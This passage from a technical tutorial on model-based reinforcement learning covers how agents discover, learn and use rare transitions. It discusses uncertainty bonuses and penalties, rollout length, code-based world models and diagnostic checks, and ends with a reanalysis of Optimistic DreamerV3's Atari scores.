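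A designer can avoid the bias by weighting situations instead of outcomes. If the agent replays all pulls of the handle more often, including the failures, the predicted chance of opening stays at one in 1,000 and the model still devotes more of its capacity to the handle. Multi-DEX's buffers instead select episodes by reward, so with a stiff latch they would keep the successful pulls and discard most of the failures.

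If the weights must depend on the outcome, there are two standard corrections. The agent can convert the prediction back with

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)},$$

which turns 50.5% at a weight of 50 into 2%. This requires a known, fixed weight, so it suits two buffers better than priorities that change during training. Alternatively, the agent can sample a flip 50 times as often and divide its loss by 50 each time. In a buffer of 10,000 transitions, a lone flip then appears about once in three batches of 64 instead of once in 156, and the model receives frequent small corrections instead of rare large ones. The best-fitting model is the same as before, though, so this helps a network that trains erratically more than one that is too small to represent the flip.

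### Models written as code

A neural network has to change many weights slightly to learn the switch, while a program needs one line, such as "if the tip is inside the blue region, turn the switch on". A single observation can justify adding that line. Several recent agents therefore have a language model write the dynamics model as code.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, revise such a program through counterexamples:

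1. The agent acts, stores the transition and compares the outcome with the program's prediction.
2. If the two differ, the agent stops its current plan and briefly collects related cases.
3. A language model rewrites the program to account for them.
4. The agent checks the new program against every stored transition. If it predicts any of them wrongly, the rewriting continues.

The acceptance test has no averages in it. For all stored steps $\ell$, the program's transition function $\hat T$ and reward function $\hat R$ must satisfy

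$$\hat T(s_\ell,a_\ell) = s_{\ell+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat R(s_\ell,a_\ell,s_{\ell+1}) = r_\ell,$$

at least for the parts of the state that the agent compares. One flip among 10,000 transitions is enough to reject a program that leaves the switch off. A prediction of 0.02 fails on all 50 similar transitions, so the language model has to find a condition that separates the flip from the other 49.

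To help with this search, OPINE-World counts the effects of each action on each type of object in each context. Its games are deterministic, so if an action seems to have two different effects on the same type of object in the same context, the agent is missing some distinction. The lone flip that a Gaussian process would treat as an outlier is therefore useful evidence. OPINE-World passes the combinations of action, object type and context with the most unexplained variation to the language model, which tries to split them by another property, such as which side of an edge the arm is on.

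Courtis and colleagues tested the agent on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out unfamiliar rules. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% alone and 78.4% within OPINE-World. The scoring compares the agent's use of actions with that of humans. Without the counts and the exploration they guide, the score was 58.2%. It fell most in games where this version never discovered a rule it needed, so the difference reflects the value of finding transitions more than that of remembering them.

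A program can also store the wrong rule. A single flip could be explained by "the tip entered the blue region", "the first joint passed 40 degrees" or "17 steps went by", and each rule reproduces the whole buffer. Only further trials can distinguish between them. Courtis and colleagues note that agreement with past data does not guarantee correct predictions about objects the agent has never visited. They also limit their method to deterministic, discrete worlds. With the stiff latch, a deterministic rule about pulling could pass the test only by memorising irrelevant details of the successful pull.

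*PoE-World* (2025) models random transitions by combining many small programs, each with a weight fitted to the data. This probably brings back some of the difficulty of learning rare transitions, because a rule with only one supporting example has little effect on the fit.

Code can also represent a transition that the agent has never seen. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) requires the agent's Python program to explain its past interactions and to be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find a sequence of actions that earns a reward in the program. A program that never gives a reward may fit all the data, but it fails this requirement. The language model has to propose a way to earn one, perhaps that touching the blue region makes the green goal give a reward. If the agent tries this and gets nothing, the failure becomes a counterexample, and the next program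 must contain a different way to earn a reward.

This resembles the optimism of R-max, but a language model's guesses replace the fictitious state of maximum reward. The guesses can be far more selective, since a language model has learned that switches and keys tend to matter, but they may never include an unusual mechanism. Tang and colleagues report that WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning on grid worlds and planning tasks. However, it relies on a ready-made symbolic description of the state. *Twin* (2026) works from raw game frames and separates the requirement to fit the data from the requirement to be optimistic. Its program must match every observed transition before the agent acts on it, and optimism enters only through planning and the search for goals.

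An agent that can read the environment's source code doesn't have to discover a rare transition or learn it from examples, because a branch that runs once in a million steps is as easy to read as one that runs every time. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the source code and asked it to write a policy. The resulting policies matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. For a task with an accessible simulator, reading the code is worth trying before any of the methods above, but a robot facing a real drawer has no such code to read.

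## Deciding how far to trust the model beyond its data

To find a rare transition, an agent has to act where its model has little data. Predictions are least reliable there, so a planner searching for high return may choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. The agent can reduce this risk by trusting its model less, but if it trusts the model too little, it won't follow a correct plan to a distant reward.

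### Model exploitation

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates model exploitation with a maze. The real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the agent's model wrongly includes a three-step route through a wall. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −1. Under the model, the shortcut is worth 7 and the real route 3, so the planner picks the shortcut. In the real maze, the agent pushes against the wall and loses 1 per step.

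An agent that learns online corrects this error by walking into the wall, storing what happened and retraining its model, which should then predict a solid wall. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test the wall. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that no further data will correct such a mistake. More training in the model only makes the policy better at taking a shortcut that doesn't exist. Mu and Su (2023) write in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that planning in a model learned from recordings can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

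The agent can't reject every unfamiliar shortcut, because the wall might really have a gap. It may have no way to tell whether the gap is real until it tries the shortcut.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem by how a model ranks policies. A learned model $\hat p$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(p^*,\pi) > J(p^*,\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\hat p,\pi') > J(\hat p,\pi).$$

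In the maze, $\pi$ is the real route and $\pi'$ is the shortcut. This definition is broader than the usual one because it also covers an agent that wrongly ranks a safe action above a door to a high-reward room. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, practically every imperfect model has such a reversal, even among near-optimal policies.

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when a model can't reverse two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is guaranteed if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

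$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action. For $\varepsilon = 1$, a model that misses a 5% transition is safe only up to a horizon of about 5.5 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where the horizon is 100 steps, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0001. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a single wrong prediction anywhere determines $\delta$, so few learned models will meet it over long horizons.

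### A bonus or a penalty for uncertainty

An agent can respond to uncertainty by seeking it out or by avoiding it. Both responses fit one formula:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \omega\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the model's estimated uncertainty. A positive $\omega$ gives an exploration bonus, as in SOMBRL, and a negative $\omega$ gives a penalty. At zero, the agent is exploit-only.

Suppose the maze agent knows the seven-step route, worth 3, and is considering an untested route with a total uncertainty of 5. The table shows the untested route's adjusted value for two possible predictions.

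| Prediction for the untested route | Bonus, $\omega = 1$ | No adjustment | Penalty, $\omega = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an opening, so the return is 7 | 12, tries it | 7, tries it | 2, stays with the known route |
| The wall is solid, so the return is −1 | 4, tries it | −1, stays with the known route | −6, stays with the known route |

The penalty protects the agent from a false opening, and the bonus lets it find a real one that the model doesn't predict. The exploit-only agent has neither, so it falls for the false opening and misses the real one.

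A bonus is suitable when the agent can still collect data and failed attempts are acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that learning in a model leads to the best policy only if the agent explores widely enough to make the model accurate where it matters. A penalty suits a fixed dataset, or a final policy that must not take risks. The same project may need both, with a bonus while the robot collects data and a penalty when engineers train the policy they will deploy. Some exploration methods are already cautious. Multi-DEX favours trajectories with low model uncertainty, and the planner in *Second Thoughts* requires a clear predicted advantage.

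Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, uses the penalty $r - \lambda u$. They prove that if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its real return. The agent can therefore maximise a cautious estimate. One version of the proof sets

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 99, and an uncertainty of just 0.01 cancels almost a full step's reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ from the variance that the model predicts, which has no such guarantee.

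The choice of uncertainty penalty matters for rare random outcomes. Predicted variance can include randomness in the environment, so a penalty based on it could discourage pulling a stiff latch no matter how much data there is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual penalty as ensemble disagreement, which should shrink with more data.

MOReL, another offline method from 2020, replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. If the uncertainty about a state and action exceeds the threshold, the imagined episode ends in a penalised state. R-max does the opposite, sending unknown actions to a fictitious state of maximum reward. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a threshold, because it lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

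The penalty weight $\lambda$ needs tuning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested several values on recorded data from a four-legged robot. A value of 1 worked well. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high imagined rewards by exploiting model errors, and at 2 or more, it became too cautious. The useful range was narrow, though the numbers depend on the scale of $u$ and of the rewards.

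An uncertainty penalty can still let the agent move far from its data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that common uncertainty estimates are good at detecting errors in predicted dynamics but less accurate at detecting distance from the dataset. A model can generalise well to some distant states and fail at nearer ones. Offline pessimism therefore allows some new behaviour but probably treats rare transitions badly. If the dataset contains one successful flip of a switch, the models may disagree about the result because there is only one example, and the penalty then steers the policy away from flipping the switch.

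Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead of avoiding its uncertain parts. In their method, a judge compares pairs of imagined rollouts and picks the more physically realistic one. A person would reject a rollout that passes through a wall, even if it reaches the goal sooner. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when the method concentrated on uncertain states, and to 93.2% when it chose states uniformly.

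The evidence is preliminary because a program that knew the true dynamics replaced the human judge. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 real transitions, so real data is far more efficient when the agent can get it. A human judge might also reject a rare transition that is real, such as a hidden switch that opens a wall.

### Short imagined rollouts

Errors build up in long rollouts because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of a serious error, a 15-step rollout has a 74% chance of containing none, while a 60-step rollout has only a 30% chance.

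*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limits the accumulation of model errors by using many short rollouts. Its method, MBPO, picks a real state from the replay buffer, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and repeats this 400 times for every real step. The policy trains on the results. Because every rollout starts from a real state, errors accumulate for only $k$ steps.

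Janner and colleagues also derive a bound that shows the trade-off. A policy's real return is at least its return under this scheme minus

$$\frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy. The first term in the brackets comes from relying on states that the old policy visited. Longer rollouts reduce this term but increase the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the model offers no benefit if $\epsilon_m$ equals $\epsilon_\pi$. The best rollout length is 11 steps if $\epsilon_m$ is 10% smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$, and 69 steps if it is half as large. The bound shows how strongly the right length depends on model quality, but it is too loose to set $k$ directly.

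Janner and colleagues used one-step rollouts on some tasks and gradually increased the length to 15 or 25 steps on others. On a simulated hopping robot, increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps worked best, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them gave worse results. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

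The predicted returns on this task closely followed the real ones, so the policy didn't seem to exploit the model. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. This eases the concern about false shortcuts but not the one about rare transitions, because an exploit-only agent tends not to correct underestimates.

Short rollouts also can't reach a reward far from where they begin. Suppose a reward lies 60 steps from the start, rollouts last 15 steps, and the agent has reached the reward once. If the buffer holds 100,000 states, only about 15 of them are close enough for a rollout to include the reward, so about one rollout in 6,700 begins at one of them. At MBPO's rate, such a rollout occurs about once every 17 real steps. The critic then has to propagate the reward's value back to the start. If each round of training covers at most 15 steps, the reward can't affect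 the agent's choices at the start until at least four rounds have passed.

If the agent has never been within 15 steps of the reward, the critic has no value to pass back to earlier states. A designer still needs the critic to account for rewards beyond the end of a rollout. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that shorter rollouts reduce the error in predicted return, but that a policy trained only on the shortest rollouts ignores future rewards.

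Choosing better starting states can help more than lengthening the rollouts. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robot policies in a video world model, which sometimes predicts a successful grasp when the real one fails. They start some rollouts near critical moments, especially where the current policy has failed, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach first. They also collect new real data after the policy changes and use it to refine the model.

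On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method of training in imagination reached 50.9% with the same amount of real data. The new method's video model was also better, so the starting states explain only part of the gain.

Another option is to vary the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting its rollouts accordingly. This works only if the model's estimated uncertainty rises when a rollout goes wrong, which may not happen in latent world models.

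### Falling uncertainty, growing error

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty tracks errors in the kind of latent model that Dreamer uses. They trained agents from camera images on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. They tested continuous and discrete latent states, and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predicted the next latent state.

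For every run, they classed the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state, then replayed the same actions in the simulator. To compare the predictions with the simulator's results, they added a decoder that translated the latent states into body positions. The decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance.

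The error in body position grew during imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but uncertainty stayed low from familiar starts and quickly fell from high to that same level from unfamiliar ones. When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones, so the growing error came from predicting without new observations.

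Berger and colleagues attribute this to the rollout drifting towards latent states that resemble the training data. The five networks agree there, although the real body would be somewhere else. For comparison, they ran an ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, but its uncertainty remained high, so the agent could at least detect that the predictions were unreliable.

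The unfamiliar starts were chosen for their high uncertainty, so some of the decrease in uncertainty may just be a return to typical values. That wouldn't explain why the error kept growing at the same time.

The drift also inflated predicted rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random states per run, the model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because a trained agent's familiar states are mostly ones where it performs well.

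Berger and colleagues describe the attraction as an observation, not a definitive finding, because their only evidence for it is two-dimensional plots of the latent states. They also limit their explanation of the overestimated rewards to tasks with dense reward. They suspect the cause is how these models learn their latent states, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't fix the problem.

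They did not test exploration bonuses, but their results suggest a problem for bonuses meant to find rare transitions. Suppose each step of a 15-step path through unfamiliar states should earn a bonus of 1. If the imagined path drifts back to familiar states and the bonus halves every two steps, the total is about 3.4 instead of 15. The agent would then undervalue long paths through unfamiliar states, which are often the ones that lead to rare transitions. A penalty would weaken in the same way, even though the predictions are least reliable on these paths.

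The effect on predicted reward could also reverse when rewards are sparse. Before the first success, all the familiar states have zero reward, so drift towards them would make the model predict no reward for a promising trajectory. These are inferences, and the problem can't always prevent exploration, since Plan2Explore gathered useful data on many control tasks with a disagreement bonus in a Dreamer-style model. Its rollouts were probably short enough, or its tasks easy enough, for the early steps to give a usable signal.

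### Lucid Dreaming and its evidence

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a measure of uncertainty that depends on how much evidence supports a prediction. Disagreement and entropy depend on the prediction itself, which can be sharp even for a combination of state and action that the model has never seen. Their method, LucidWM, works with discrete latent states and gives each transition a doubt of

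$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ is a constant, usually 2. In a simple table, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had tried the action in that state, so doubt would be 1 for an untried action, 0.2 after eight tries and 0.01 after 198. By the same formula, standard DreamerV3 treats every transition as if it had 198 observations behind it.

A neural network has no such table, so LucidWM reads the evidence from the outputs that produce its predictions. An extra training loss pushes the evidence towards zero wherever real transitions don't support it.

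LucidWM then multiplies the trust in each imagined step along the rollout:

$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1-u_k}{1-\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.01.$$

Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 reduce trust to 0.37, and it stays at or below that level even if the rollout returns to familiar states. This addresses the drift that Berger and colleagues found, provided the model's doubt estimate rises before the drift begins. During training, lower trust shifts weight from the imagined rewards to the critic's estimate. When the agent chooses between plans, rewards with low trust count for little.

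The evidence that doubt detects unfamiliar situations is fairly strong. Wen and colleagues added their method to four world models and compared it with 17 other measures, using 11 of them in each of two tests. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training. Doubt was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view 77% to 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most measures applied to the unmodified models did worse than guessing. In the other test, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones, and doubt responded most strongly in all 16 combinations of model and task, though one was nearly a tie.

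It is less clear how much trust adds to a simple limit on rollout length. On one task, dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 32% of the prediction error, but across the three tasks compared, dropping the deepest steps worked about as well. Trust was more useful for comparing steps at the same depth, where it removed 11% of the error, averaged over ten runs, while entropy removed 3.6%.

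The evidence for better behaviour is weaker. In the main example, an agent walked into a repainted dead end. A rule that made it turn round when doubt stayed high let it reach the goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this was a single run. In a larger test in Crafter with 50 seeds, choosing plans by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps. LucidWM also raised the Crafter score from 9.0% to 15.6%, though the reported uncertainty covers variation between episodes, not between training runs.

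The rule for turning round discourages exploration. On the two altered maps it fired 145 times, 127 of them in the newly opened room. If the reward had been in that room, the rule would have made it harder to find. Using doubt as an exploration bonus instead seems a natural next step, but none of the experiments tests it. Like other novelty bonuses, it would help little with the stiff latch.

### Choosing rollout length, bonus size and checks

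Rollouts should start at one to five steps and lengthen only as far as the model's predictions stay accurate. To test this, practitioners can take recent real episodes that the model hasn't trained on, replay their actions in the model from stored states, and compare the predicted and real outcomes after 1, 5 and 15 steps. The comparison should measure what the reward depends on, such as whether a drawer is open, rather than the average error. If a known reward lies beyond the longest reliable rollout, practitioners can start more rollouts from stored states near it and use the critic to propagate its value to earlier states.

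The bonus should be in units of return. In the maze example, the known route is worth 3 and the untested one −1, with an uncertainty of 5. The agent tries the untested route only if $-1 + 5\omega > 3$, or $\omega > 0.8$. If it later finds a route worth 7, it will keep trying other untested routes of this kind only if $\omega > 1.6$. A reasonable first range is therefore 0.8 to 1.6. The final policy should be evaluated without the bonus. If a failed attempt could cause lasting damage, a penalty should replace the bonus.

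In a latent world model, uncertainty estimates from the first few steps after a real state should carry more weight than later ones, which may be low even when the model's predictions are wrong. Low uncertainty at the end of a long rollout is therefore not enough reason to extend it.

An agent should compare its model's predictions with real outcomes whenever its policy has changed substantially, and whenever imagined return rises but real return doesn't. When a plan depends on an untested transition, the agent should try it once in the real environment, if that is safe, before training the policy on many imagined successes. If the transition fails, the attempt adds the counterexample missing from the model's data. If it works, the agent should store the episode and start new rollouts from the states just before the transition.

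## Diagnosing a stalled agent and testing a fix

A reward curve can stay flat because the agent fails to encounter the rare transition, learn it or use it. A designer can find out which with a short series of checks, starting with the easiest.

### Counting the transition in the buffer

The designer should first count how often the needed transition occurs in the replay buffer. If the task involves opening a drawer, that means searching for steps where the drawer moves. Counting rewards instead can miss episodes in which the arm opened the drawer but failed later. If the buffer discards old data, the search should cover the whole training log.

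If the rare transition never appears in the agent's data, the agent has a discovery problem, and the later checks need data from another source. Counting attempts then shows whether the robot arm has never pulled the handle or has pulled it without success, perhaps because the latch is stiff.

When nobody knows which transition matters, returns can still help diagnose the stall. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of an agent's best 5% of episodes with that of its current policy. If both are low, the agent has found nothing worth learning, but if the best episodes are far better, it has failed to learn from what it found. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average return of a model-free agent's policy stayed near zero although its best recent episodes earned much more. Adding a novelty bonus raised returns in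 several games but also widened this gap, so an agent that explores better can still fail to learn from its best episodes.

Berseth's experiments used two model-free algorithms and four seeds, but the comparison needs only a record of returns. The comparison can mislead when outcomes depend on luck. If the best possible policy succeeds in only 10% of episodes, its best 5% of episodes are all successes, so the gap is large even though there is nothing to fix.

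### Testing the model's prediction

If the buffer contains the transition, the designer can next check whether the model predicts it in episodes it hasn't trained on. With eight examples, the designer can train four copies of the model, leaving a different two examples out of each copy's training data, and test each copy on the two it didn't see. The test should also include near misses, because a model that always predicts an open drawer would get all eight examples right. If the outcome is random, the predicted probability should match the observed frequency.

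A model with low error on the agent's own data can still be inaccurate elsewhere. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library for model-based agents, includes a tool that tests a model on a separate dataset. In its example, the model predicts poorly around near-optimal trajectories produced by another agent.

Even on the right data, average error can hide the fault. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, restore a simulator to one state, try $K$ action sequences from it, and split the model's squared error into two parts:

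$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p) - (z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2.$$

Here $p_j$ is the predicted outcome of sequence $j$, $z_j$ is the real one, and bars mark averages over the sequences. The first part is an error that all the actions share, and the second is an error in the differences between them.

Suppose pulling opens a drawer by 6 cm and waiting leaves it shut. One model predicts 16 cm for pulling and 10 cm for waiting. Its squared error is 100 for each action, but both predictions are too high by the same amount, so a planner trying to open the drawer still pulls. Another model has a squared error of only 9 for each action, but it predicts 3 cm for both, so the planner has no basis for choosing pulling over waiting.

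Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model, including DreamerV3, on four tasks. In 14 of the 16 model-task combinations, the error shared across actions was larger than the error in the differences between actions. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. With a fifth model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so neither part is a reliable guide alone. The safest check is whether the model ranks the useful action above its alternatives from the same state.

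If the model fails here, the remedies are those for learning from few examples, such as replaying the relevant situations more often.

### Starting the planner near the transition

If the prediction is good, the designer can start the planner or the trained policy one step before the transition and check whether it makes the transition. Repeating the test from 5, 15 and 30 steps back shows how far away the agent can start and still succeed. If it succeeds from nearby but not from further away, the reward's value has probably not been propagated back far enough.

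Failure from one step away points to the search or to the score that guides it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separate the two by giving the planner's own scoring rule a solution that is known to work. In terms of predicted return $\hat J$, the search is at fault if

$$\hat J(a_{\text{known}}) > \max_{a \in \mathcal{C}} \hat J(a),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the action sequences that the planner tried. The planner would have chosen the known solution if it had come across it. Otherwise the score is at fault, since it rates a failing plan at least as highly as one that works. A successful episode from the buffer can supply the known solution.

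On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, 29 of one planner's 34 failures were search failures. On Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. The scoring rule was sound there, since it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes. When applied to the model's predictions, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only where search was the main fault, and the improvement was clear with only one of the models.

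Dreamer has no planner, but the designer can run a similar check by replaying the stored successful actions in the model. The designer then compares their predicted return, including the critic's value estimate for the final state, with that of the current policy. If the stored actions score higher, the actor needs more training. If they score lower, the dynamics model, the reward model or the critic is wrong.

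### Demonstrations, true dynamics and action costs

Adding a few successful demonstrations to the buffer tests whether the agent can learn once it no longer has to discover the transition. In the Atari game *Freeway*, an agent has to move up about 70 times in a row before it gets its first reward. *STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its world-model agent scored 0 without demonstrations and 34 with one, above the human reference score of 30, so discovery was clearly the obstacle. If demonstrations don't help, the problem is in the model or the planner. Demonstrations are less suitable as a permanent addition when reward is dense. In *Ms. Pacman*, one seemed to hold the agent back.

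Planning in the true simulator removes model error. If the planner succeeds there, the learned model was missing something, and the buffer count shows whether the model lacked data or failed to learn from the data it had. If the planner still fails, a better model alone won't fix the agent.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran this test on two tasks. Planning with the true dynamics raised success from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-moving task, but lowered it slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, on a task that required moving between two rooms. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on the cube task and 86 of the 87 on the room task, neither of the two recorded planning rounds contained an action sequence that reached the goal. One remedy is to start the search from a retrieved demonstration, which was part of a method that reached 94.7% success on the cube task and 99.2% on the room task with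 the same search budget.

The last check is for deception. The designer sets action costs to zero, removes them from the stored rewards, and trains the agent again. If the agent now finds the reward, the costs were deterring it from trying, as they deterred the greedy pendulum agent. The designer can restore the costs once the agent has learned the task, since the best policy without them may be wasteful. If the agent still doesn't find the reward, the reward may be too rare to find by chance, or a lesser reward may be keeping the agent from reaching it. Removing the lesser reward for a few runs tests the second explanation.

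### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Hurdle | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| No example in the log and few attempts | Encountering the transition | Deliberate exploration or demonstrations |
| No example despite many attempts | Encountering it, because the outcome is improbable | Optimism about the chance of success |
| Agent finds the reward only at zero action cost | Encountering it, because trying looks too costly | Optimism, an exploration bonus, or costs that start later |
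| Examples exist, but the model gets held-out ones wrong | Learning it | Replay those situations more often; predict discrete outcomes |
| Known solution scores below a failing plan because the predicted events are wrong | Learning it | Correct the dynamics or reward model along both plans |
| Predictions are right, but the agent succeeds only from nearby | Using it | Start rollouts closer to the reward; train the critic more |
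| Known solution scores best, but the planner misses it | Using it | Search more, or start from a stored success |

A hypothetical robot arm shows how the checks work together. It receives a reward of 10 for opening a drawer and loses 0.02 for each step it moves. Opening the drawer takes 40 steps, so success yields a total reward of 9.2. After 500 episodes of 100 steps each, the arm stands still and receives no reward.

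The log contains eight drawer openings, all from the first 60 episodes, so the arm has already reached the transition. Four retrained models correctly predict seven of the eight held-out openings and 38 of 40 near misses, so the model has learned it too. When the policy starts 5 steps before an opening, it opens the drawer all eight times. It succeeds seven times from 15 steps away and never from 30.

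The arm's imagined rollouts last 15 steps. From the usual starting position, the first 15 steps of a stored success give a total reward of −0.3, and the critic values the state they lead to at 0. The plan therefore scores −0.3, while standing still scores 0. The fault is in the critic, which should value that state at 9.5 because the arm is then 25 steps from a reward of 10.

The other checks support the same diagnosis. With five demonstrations in the buffer, the arm still fails in all 20 test episodes. With action costs at zero, the stored success and standing still both score 0, so the arm wanders and opens the drawer once in 20 episodes. The costs explain why it stands still, but removing them doesn't correct the critic. The failure doesn't come from too little exploration, so instead of adding an exploration bonus, the designer should start more rollouts from states 15 to 40 steps before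 an opening and train the critic on them.

### Comparing the fix with the original agent

The right comparison for any fix is the same agent without it. For an exploration bonus, that means setting its weight to zero and changing nothing else. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of comparison for several published bonuses by adding each to the same learning algorithm. None gave a significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or the other hard exploration games. On easier games, some did worse than exploring with occasional random actions.

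Both versions need the same number of real steps, including any exploration beforehand, and the same amount of training and tuning. The number of steps can decide the result. On the ten Meta-World tasks of Tran and Yu, their method's lead over its base agent appeared only in the second half of training. Halfway through, the two had almost the same average success (0.43 and 0.42). On a bin-picking task, the new method was far behind at halfway (0.01 against 0.48) but finished ahead (0.92 against 0.61). A short run can also put exploration at a disadvantage. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) reports that exploration bonuses cause bias and slow coverage when samples are few.

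Designers should report the share of runs that ever found the reward separately from the final score, which should leave out any exploration bonus. If a bonus raises that share from 20% to 80% but the score doesn't change, the bonus has solved the discovery problem and the remaining fault is elsewhere.

Each run either finds a rare reward or doesn't, so a few seeds give little information about an agent's success rate. If the true rate is 30%, five runs all fail with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Nine runs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. Comparing two agents takes many more. With five runs each, even 3 successes against 0 is weak evidence, because if the agents were equally good, all three successes would come from the same agent one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 42 runs of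 each agent.

### A worked case: the Atari scores of Optimistic DreamerV3

*Optimistic World Models* biases the learned model towards imagined transitions with high returns. It reports that this raised DreamerV3's mean human-normalised score on Atari 100K from 97.45% to 152.68%, with ten seeds for each version. The benchmark gives an agent about two hours of play in each of 26 games, and the score sets random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%.

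Recomputing the scores game by game shows which games account for the gain. The last column gives each game's contribution to the rise in the average, in percentage points.

| Game | DreamerV3, mean (median) | Optimistic version, mean (median) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krull* | 8,320 (8,955) | 16,816 (7,215) | +30.6 |
| *Up N Down* | 24,954 (14,185) | 91,717 (51,325) | +23.0 |
| *Road Runner* | 11,330 (11,550) | 15,930 (16,050) | +2.3 |
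| *Boxing* | 79.3 (79) | 74.3 (78.5) | −1.6 |
| *Private Eye* | 893.9 (100) | 1,676.4 (100) | +0.04 |
| *Freeway* | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 |
| The other 20 games together | | | +0.9 |

*Krull* and *Up N Down* account for 97% of the gain. Over the other 24 games, the average rises only from 70.2% to 72.0%. The optimistic version has the higher mean in 14 games and the lower in 11, which is close to what chance would produce. The median across games is 22.9% for both agents.

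The *Krull* result depends on a few extreme scores, since its mean doubles while its median falls. The average of the middle six runs also falls, from 8,737 to 7,213, so the best two must have averaged at least 55,000 to produce the reported mean. The means for games that award points in hundreds, such as *Road Runner*, are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each run contributed a single episode. If so, two high-scoring episodes could explain more than half of the headline gain. The improvement in *Up N Down* is much more convincing because the median more than triples, but Mete and colleagues class that game as dense-reward.

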